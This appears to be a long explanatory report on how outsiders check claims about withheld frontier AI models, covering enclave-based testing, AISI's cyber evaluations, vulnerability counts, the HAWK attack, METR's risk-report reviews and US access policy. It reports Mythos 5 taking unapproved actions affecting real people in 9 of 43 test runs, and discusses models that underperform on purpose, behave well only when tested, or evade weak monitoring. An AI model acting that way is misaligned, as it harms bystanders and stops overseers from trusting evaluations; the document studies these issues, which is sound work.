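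1. They agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs the program's hash. Both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends the model and the intermediary sends the questions, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The program asks the model the questions, grades the answers and releases only the score.
5. The chip signs the score along with hashes of the model and the questions.

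The intermediary never sees the model, and the developer can't train its next model on the questions. The signed result shows which model got what score on which test. It would also prevent the developer from secretly changing the model partway through the test.

Attestation doesn't show that the model in the enclave is the one the developer made the claim about. A developer that wanted to look safe could submit a weaker version. The intermediary could compare the submitted model's hash with that of the model customers use, but only if the customers' model also runs in an enclave that can attest to it. If the developer hasn't released the model, there may be nothing to compare.

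Hiding the answers also makes a test harder to interpret. If AISI had seen only a score of zero, it couldn't have known that Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part of the industrial test. The two sides could agree to release more information, but a full transcript of a successful attack would contain the secret.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a processor flaw like Meltdown or Spectre could expose an enclave's contents. The risk is greater when one side physically controls the computer. In a test of a withheld model, that side would usually be the developer, which might be able to tamper with the hardware to read the questions or forge a result.

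An enclave still reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other. It is most useful for a fixed test with short answers, because the two sides can agree on the program in advance and a score reveals little. A long hacking test is harder to fit inside an enclave, since it would also have to contain the simulated network and the tools the model uses.

### Claims that a program can't grade

Factoring, Google's proof and an automatic test in an enclave all need a program that can decide whether the result is correct. For many hacking claims, such a program exists or someone could write one. It can check whether an attack crashed the target, changed a protected file or read a secret number. This can settle whether the attack worked, though people may still argue about how realistic the target was.

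No program can prove the claim "our model would help a novice build a biological weapon". Testers can't safely try that, so they have to use proxies. A developer could use an enclave to prove that its model answered 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. Experts would still have to judge whether those questions covered the steps where novices get stuck, and whether someone with no training could follow the answers.

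The developer could have another AI model grade long answers inside the enclave, so that no person had to read them. The signed result would prove what grade the second model gave. To check whether its grades were reliable, experts would have to grade similar answers themselves and compare the results, and the most informative answers to compare would be the dangerous ones.

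## What have outsiders confirmed about withheld models so far?

In the most important outside check of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave AISI access to the model, and AISI measured how well it attacked simulated targets. The check didn't involve any cryptography. Other outsiders have since reproduced bugs that Anthropic's models found, judged an attack on a signature scheme and read an unpublished risk report. They confirmed a good deal, though their findings were often narrower than what the developer had announced.

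### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In these challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used its simulated networks. One of them, called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

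In several ways, this test was easier than a real break-in. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. However, a budget above AISI's 100 million tokens would probably have improved the results. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

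Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI later tested the newer version, which captured The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial plant, in 3 of 10. By this time AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them every time, although AISI estimated that each would take an expert at least eight hours and allowed the model only 2.5 million tokens. AISI had no harder tasks in that set, so the perfect score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

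These tests didn't cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser, because AISI had deliberately left a way into its test networks for models to find.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested one of the conditions that AISI had left out. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos was the only model that broke into Booz Allen's test network from outside without a stolen password or other credential. It scored 80, and the next best model scored 49. Booz Allen then undercut its own ranking by pairing Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18, with cheap additional software.

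### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Checking Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws was different, because somebody had to examine the flaws themselves. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of the first 198 reports, but that figure doesn't measure whether the bugs were real. Carlini and colleagues add that 98% of the ratings were within one level, so the contractors and the model differed by more than that on only about four reports.

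Those reports also weren't a random sample, because another copy of Mythos Preview had screened out trivial findings and Anthropic had then sent the contractors the most severe ones.

Anthropic has since published much fuller figures on its vulnerability dashboard. The counts for 2 November 2026 cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models together:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
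| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reported findings in the table are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Outside firms reviewed only 1,862 of the reported findings before they went out. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Over 4,000 confirmed findings had not been sent out after outside review. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything that it and the firms have confirmed.

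The firms reproduced each bug, judged its severity and wrote a report for the maintainer. They confirmed 6,009 of 6,376, or 94.2%, and rejected the rest. If the same rate held for the 31,590 candidates they hadn't reviewed, almost 30,000 more flaws would be real, but it may not hold.

That calculation works only if the reviewed findings are typical of the rest, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look critical or severe. The reviewed findings may also contain a different mix of bugs. Suppose 98% of the candidates that visibly crash a program are real, but only 50% of the others are. If crashes made up 92% of the reviewed candidates, the firms would confirm about 94% overall. But about 57% of the remaining candidates would be real if only 15% of them were crashes, which is 18,000 instead of 30,000. These percentages are invented, but the dashboard has no data that would rule out similar ones.

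The firms could estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points by reviewing 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random. This review would add only about 6% to the findings they have already reviewed.

The firms also define a real flaw generously. They count bugs that were already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic defends this by saying that it learns about such problems only after the maintainer has read the report.

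Anthropic chose and hired all six firms, so the firms have some of the same reasons to be lenient that the auditors in Gujarat had. The important difference is that maintainers see the reports later and can reject them, so a firm that confirmed many bogus reports would risk its reputation.

Maintainers' responses are therefore better evidence. An acknowledgement is weak evidence, because a maintainer can reply to a report without agreeing with it. A patch is much stronger, because the maintainer accepted that something was wrong and changed the code. The 629 patches are only 12% of the reported findings, but patches take a long time to write, so this is best read as a minimum. However, a patch doesn't show that an attacker could have used the flaw to do serious harm.

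### The sceptics' case

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, where four of Mythos Preview's five reports were false alarms. If 94.2% of findings were real in every project, four or more false alarms would occur in about one of every 18,500 sets of five reports. Part of the gap may arise because a maintainer can dismiss a report that an outside firm would count as real. But it seems clear that the model does far worse on some software than it does overall, and curl's heavily audited code had less left to find.

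By contrast, more security bugs were found in Firefox in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to the online *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, which lists an account of securing the browser with Mythos Preview. As with Glasswing's other partners, a bigger search may explain part of the increase.

The dashboard now answers Heidy Khlaaf's complaint about missing false-positive rates for the findings that the firms reviewed, though not for the rest.

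Carlini and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on Khlaaf's other complaint, the lack of a comparison with existing tools. The standard automatic method for finding bugs is fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs until one makes it crash. They ran Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a large programme that fuzzes open-source software. It took complete control of ten fully patched targets, while Claude Opus 4.6 took control of none.

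It also found a bug in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, that years of fuzzing had missed. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice has that number. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, FFmpeg treats an empty place in the table as part of slice 65,535, writes outside its memory and crashes.

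The mistake in FFmpeg became a vulnerability in 2010, and fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it ever since. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack, though. Their several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found other flaws. This is good evidence that the model can find flaws fuzzers miss, but it doesn't compare what each would find for the same money.

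The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 was weak because, as Epoch AI noted, it used the early version of Mythos Preview. A more lasting objection is that neither AISI's results nor Anthropic's bug counts show how Mythos Preview would do against a competent security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that tests need active defenders, because models may soon solve every network without them. The claim that the model finds real flaws in important software has held up well, but there is still much less outside evidence that it changes what attackers can do to well-run organisations.

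### The HAWK attack

Anthropic's attack on HAWK is the clearest case in which the people best able to find a mistake saw the evidence first. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It had survived two years of expert review.

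Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A symmetry is a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself, as a grid of squares does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack on HAWK, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Mythos Preview did.

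The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security originally claimed for HAWK. Longer keys would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, then announced it in July and notified NIST's public mailing list. Ivezic reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. This is strong confirmation, because they understood the scheme better than anyone and had every reason to look for an error in the attack.

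The attack was also relatively easy to check. It runs from start to finish, so someone can generate a key and see whether the attack recovers it.

Anthropic's other main result that day was much harder to verify. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The weakened version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the usual ten. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can run it because the attacker would first need to have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. An intermediary may need far more time to check results like this than the model needed to produce them.

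HAWK's designers could confirm the mathematics but not Anthropic's account of how the model found it. The researcher who worked with Mythos Preview wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography and reportedly helped mostly with project management. Readers still depend on Anthropic for this account of the researcher's role and for the 60-hour figure.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could tell its designers, wait a few weeks and publish everything. Anthropic acknowledged in July that researchers would need a different plan for a weakness in cryptography already in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced such weaknesses without publishing any methods.

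### Zero Energy

AISI's April tests did not establish whether a model could take over a network with stronger defences. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had done so, although nobody was defending the network at the time.

OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when it launched the model in November. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The public can use the model only with its safeguards on, so outsiders can't easily check what it does without them.

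Before the launch, AISI spent four days, 10 to 13 November, testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the test network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

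| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the true success rate were below about 78%, there would be less than a 5% chance of twelve successes in twelve runs. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

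AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results come from one simulated network and bear mainly on the part of the "Critical" definition about new attacks on hardened targets. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. More runs with the same setup can't correct for that error, so AISI would have to fix it and repeat the test to find out how often the models succeed without the head start.

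The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about the older of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but did not break into any fully hardened target. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

Irregular's evasion results may help explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 52% of the tasks that tested avoiding detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. No security team was watching Zero Energy, so even a clumsy attacker wouldn't have been caught. AISI's result therefore shows that these models can get through a good design on their own, but not how often a real security team would catch them.

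Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' models in future. Zero Energy took five months to make, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, so those tests may need a harder network.

### METR's reading of an unpublished report

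Some claims depend on how a company trains and supervises its models, so hacking tests can't settle them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argued this partly because the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, and because Anthropic could probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic published the report with some passages removed.

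In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. They judged Anthropic's evidence using only the full internal report and collected none of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

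Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict stayed the same, but a reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake matters more with each new model, because an argument that rests on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable. The public still can't see the examples and has to take METR's word for what they imply.

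A second METR review covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR much more information than for the first, including the private report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models that existed in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

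For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also shared the models' raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and unpublished information about how staff used and monitored the models.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Outside reviews sometimes lead to visible changes. METR had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, and expected Anthropic to update the public version in the ways METR's revised review anticipated (METR, 2026).

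In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test, which prompted a larger investigation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions AISI hadn't approved that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. Anthropic published its own study of the model's behaviour in October.

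The evidence on how often companies respond to outside findings is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Researchers led by Stephen Casper identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk, and for 154 of these (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

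They counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly connected it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or only investigated it, would count as not having responded. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

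Governments did little to fill the gap. The study looked for policy effects from a wider group of 211 findings and found them for 40, only one of which involved binding action. It compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fix.

Secrecy makes the missing responses harder to interpret. A developer that explained exactly how it fixed a dangerous weakness might teach attackers how to exploit the same weakness in another company's model. But an evaluator that found the weakness could retest the model and report whether the flaw was still there, without describing the flaw.

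## Who gets to test, and who decides what they may publish?

AISI and METR could check withheld models only because the developers gave them access. A developer usually decides how much outsiders see, and sometimes what they may say afterwards. In 2026 the US government also became involved in both decisions.

### What each level of access can support

Evaluators often get only a few days to send a model questions and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what else a developer could give them. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate things, and combine them into three levels:

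| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs and chain of thought, including from versions without safeguards | Broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
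| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days |

AL1 is enough to confirm that a model can do something, because a tester who watches a model break into a network doesn't need to know how the model works inside. AL1 gives weaker support to a claim that a model can't do something. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

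At AL2, the tester can see how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If the dangerous answer is short, the tester can see its 0.1% probability directly instead of sampling until the answer appears. This helps much less in a long hacking test, where the model's next step depends on how the target responds.

AL2 also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A model that refuses a task or underperforms on purpose may do the task properly after fine-tuning. If it still fails, that is better evidence that it lacks the ability.

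At AL3, testers can study the numbers a model computes internally and look for signs that it is holding back. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need this kind of access because a model that can detect that it is being tested might behave well only during the test. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model (Charnock et al., 2026), and the evidence that it works came from open models.

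Checking a claim about how well a company manages risk depends more on access to information than on access to the model. METR had part of AL3 when it read Anthropic's full internal risk report, and it reached its conclusions without running any tests. In an earlier case, OpenAI gave METR only a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing secret, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

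Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four working days, which was enough to record twelve successes. If the model had failed every time, AISI would have had little time to find out why. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concludes that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

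Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Someone who sees enough of a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards in a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and closing evaluators' accounts when the work ends. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". That seems right for a few well-run evaluators, but each one is another organisation that attackers could exploit to reach the model. The Discord group reportedly got into Mythos Preview this way, through an Anthropic contractor.

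### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of judging how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. The NSA protects sensitive government systems and spies on foreign ones. The order (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

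The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to Charnock and colleagues' minimum. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

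The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Developers can therefore refuse to hand a model over, but they can't stop the NSA from classifying it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that the NSA would do so using a benchmark developers can't see or contest. The order doesn't explain how the NSA would test a withheld model if its developer refused access.

It also doesn't require the NSA to tell the public anything. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its own model performed.

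### CAISI's reports

Until then, CAISI had been the US government's main tester of AI models and had published some of its findings. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within government. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

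After the pause began, CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July. Officials may have lifted the pause by then, or it may never have covered Chinese models, so the assessment doesn't show that CAISI is free to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The order also directed agencies to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. Under the order, it is to stop participants from duplicating each other's searches, check the flaws they find, and decide which patches should come first. CERT/CC does much the same work, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are in charge of Gold Eagle, and AI models do much of the searching.

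Gold Eagle may also have power over which companies can use the most capable new models. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to dictate this. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the companies themselves, through Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, their partner lists would now need explicit government approval.

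CNBC's story relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied it, saying the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But events in June suggest that a company would find it hard to refuse. The administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, The Next Web reports. On 26 June OpenAI announced it was restricting a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

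The argument for government involvement is reasonable. Anthropic was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and an elected government has a better claim to make that choice than a company. A government may also know which hospitals or power companies are under attack.

The partner list also affects who can check a developer's claims. XBOW and Booz Allen could report on Mythos models only because they had access. If the government approves the list, a security firm may hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass the government.

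### The secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore doesn't know the criteria for a covered model, which companies the government has invited to take part, or which trusted partners get early access.

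Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean much less. A realistic test might include unpatched flaws, which attackers could exploit if the test were public. With a list of the tasks each model passed, attackers would know which one to steal or jailbreak. Even the threshold might reveal something about the NSA's own abilities, since an agency is unlikely to worry about a model that can do only what the agency itself considers routine.

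In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that the White House has kept far more secret than it needs to. He accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out an attack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

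Londoño's main objection is that secrecy defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give people a second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody outside can see the criteria, the evaluators or the results, people have to trust the White House as well as the company. They may suspect that a model passed or failed because of its developer's political connections or lack of them. He also asks whether a company would still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway.

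Other test organisers have kept their questions secret without hiding everything else. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind let outsiders test a model with private prompts. Its staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's published criteria for deciding which models pose the greatest risks with the NSA's classified ones.

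A secret test can still warn the government in time to protect its own systems and help trusted partners prepare, so Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But he is right that a secret test can't reassure anyone else. A bank outside the programme, for example, would not learn from it whether a developer's announcement was true.

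### How AISI lost access and got it back

Until Mythos 5.1, AISI had tested every Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar organisations in the US. British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

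Anthropic didn't publicly explain the decision. AISI had reported in August that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test, but nothing shows that this was the reason. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

A possible explanation emerged later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

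Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. This is a normal reason for an embargo, and the delay might have been short. But the official's account of the policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless US testers had already finished testing that model or had agreed to an exception.

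AISI could still use any of these models once they were public. But the public versions have their safeguards on, and limits on how fast customers can send requests make it slow to repeat a test many times.

The White House reportedly changed its mind within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. A month later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which confirms that OpenAI was sharing models early again but doesn't show whether Anthropic was.

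The reversal removed one obstacle but did not give AISI a right to access any model. An American developer can still refuse access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the White House could repeat its request when the next model arrives.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators who worked inside their companies with the same access as an employee. Reporters and the companies call this embedded evaluation. It could solve several problems, because an embedded evaluator could read internal reports, talk to the engineers and follow a model through training instead of getting a finished version for a week.

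The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Its members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage founded in January. Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports the main conditions:

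- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors.
- They should be able to go directly to the board.
- They should be free to publish their results, and the company should not retaliate.
- Each company should host several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

If an evaluator finds something too dangerous to publish, direct access to the board would let the evaluator tell people who have the power to make the company act. Having several evaluators would make it harder for one friendly firm to give the only opinion, unless the company chose them all for their friendliness.

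The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to an earlier headline in The Next Web, linked in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic is paying Faculty and said in the announcement that this is not how it should work. Anthropic was right, given how auditors in Gujarat behaved when the plants they checked hired and paid them. OpenAI instead plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

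Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for researchers independent of the company. By that definition, most of the people who can see a withheld model are second parties. Independent researchers can generally test only the public version, and a company's terms of service may forbid some of their methods.

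It isn't obvious which kind of evaluator would be more trustworthy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some non-profit evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI. An evaluator whose staff and donors expect AI to be dangerous might be too ready to confirm an alarming claim. A consulting firm might instead favour reassuring claims if it wants more work from the developer. Readers who know about these possible biases can learn most from a result that goes against them, such as METR's judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

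### Who edits the report

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

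The companies worried about trade secrets. Someone who spends months inside Anthropic will learn things that OpenAI would like to know, even without copying any files, and might later work at OpenAI. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second idea seems fairly harmless, though it could leave a small field short of people and make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies. Constant observation is worse, because employees may not speak frankly to an evaluator in front of a colleague who reports to management.

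Another person told Reuters that the secrets a company wants to protect can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system checks only one in fifty of a model's actions. The company could reasonably call that figure confidential, because rivals would learn how it saves money and attackers would learn how likely they were to be caught. But the figure is also the evaluator's main finding, and readers wouldn't learn much if the evaluator could write only that "monitoring could be improved."

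The talks moved quickly. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, Stan writes in summarising the Reuters story, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The companies also disputed parts of the account:

- Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work.
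- OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say so when the cuts are large.

OpenAI's version is better for readers, provided OpenAI keeps to it, because someone who knows that a report has large gaps can trust it less. A right of approval is more dangerous, since readers may never learn that a blocked report existed. Suppose ten new firms each review a model, and four of the reviews are critical. If the company blocks two of the critical reviews, readers will see six favourable reviews and two critical ones, with no reason to suspect that any are missing.

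New firms probably make more mistakes, so Anthropic's reason for checking their reports is sensible. But it could correct errors before publication without having the power to block a report. Even an unused veto, like the one Anthropic had over METR's review, can do harm, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may leave out a criticism that could prompt the company to use it.

According to an agreement seen by Reuters, companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. This would prevent a company from hiding a finding, but an evaluator could also publish something that helps attackers.

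Publication rights also can't make up for weak tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes doubts about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence. An evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still wrongly reassure the public if its tests missed a dangerous ability.

### Auditors by 31 December

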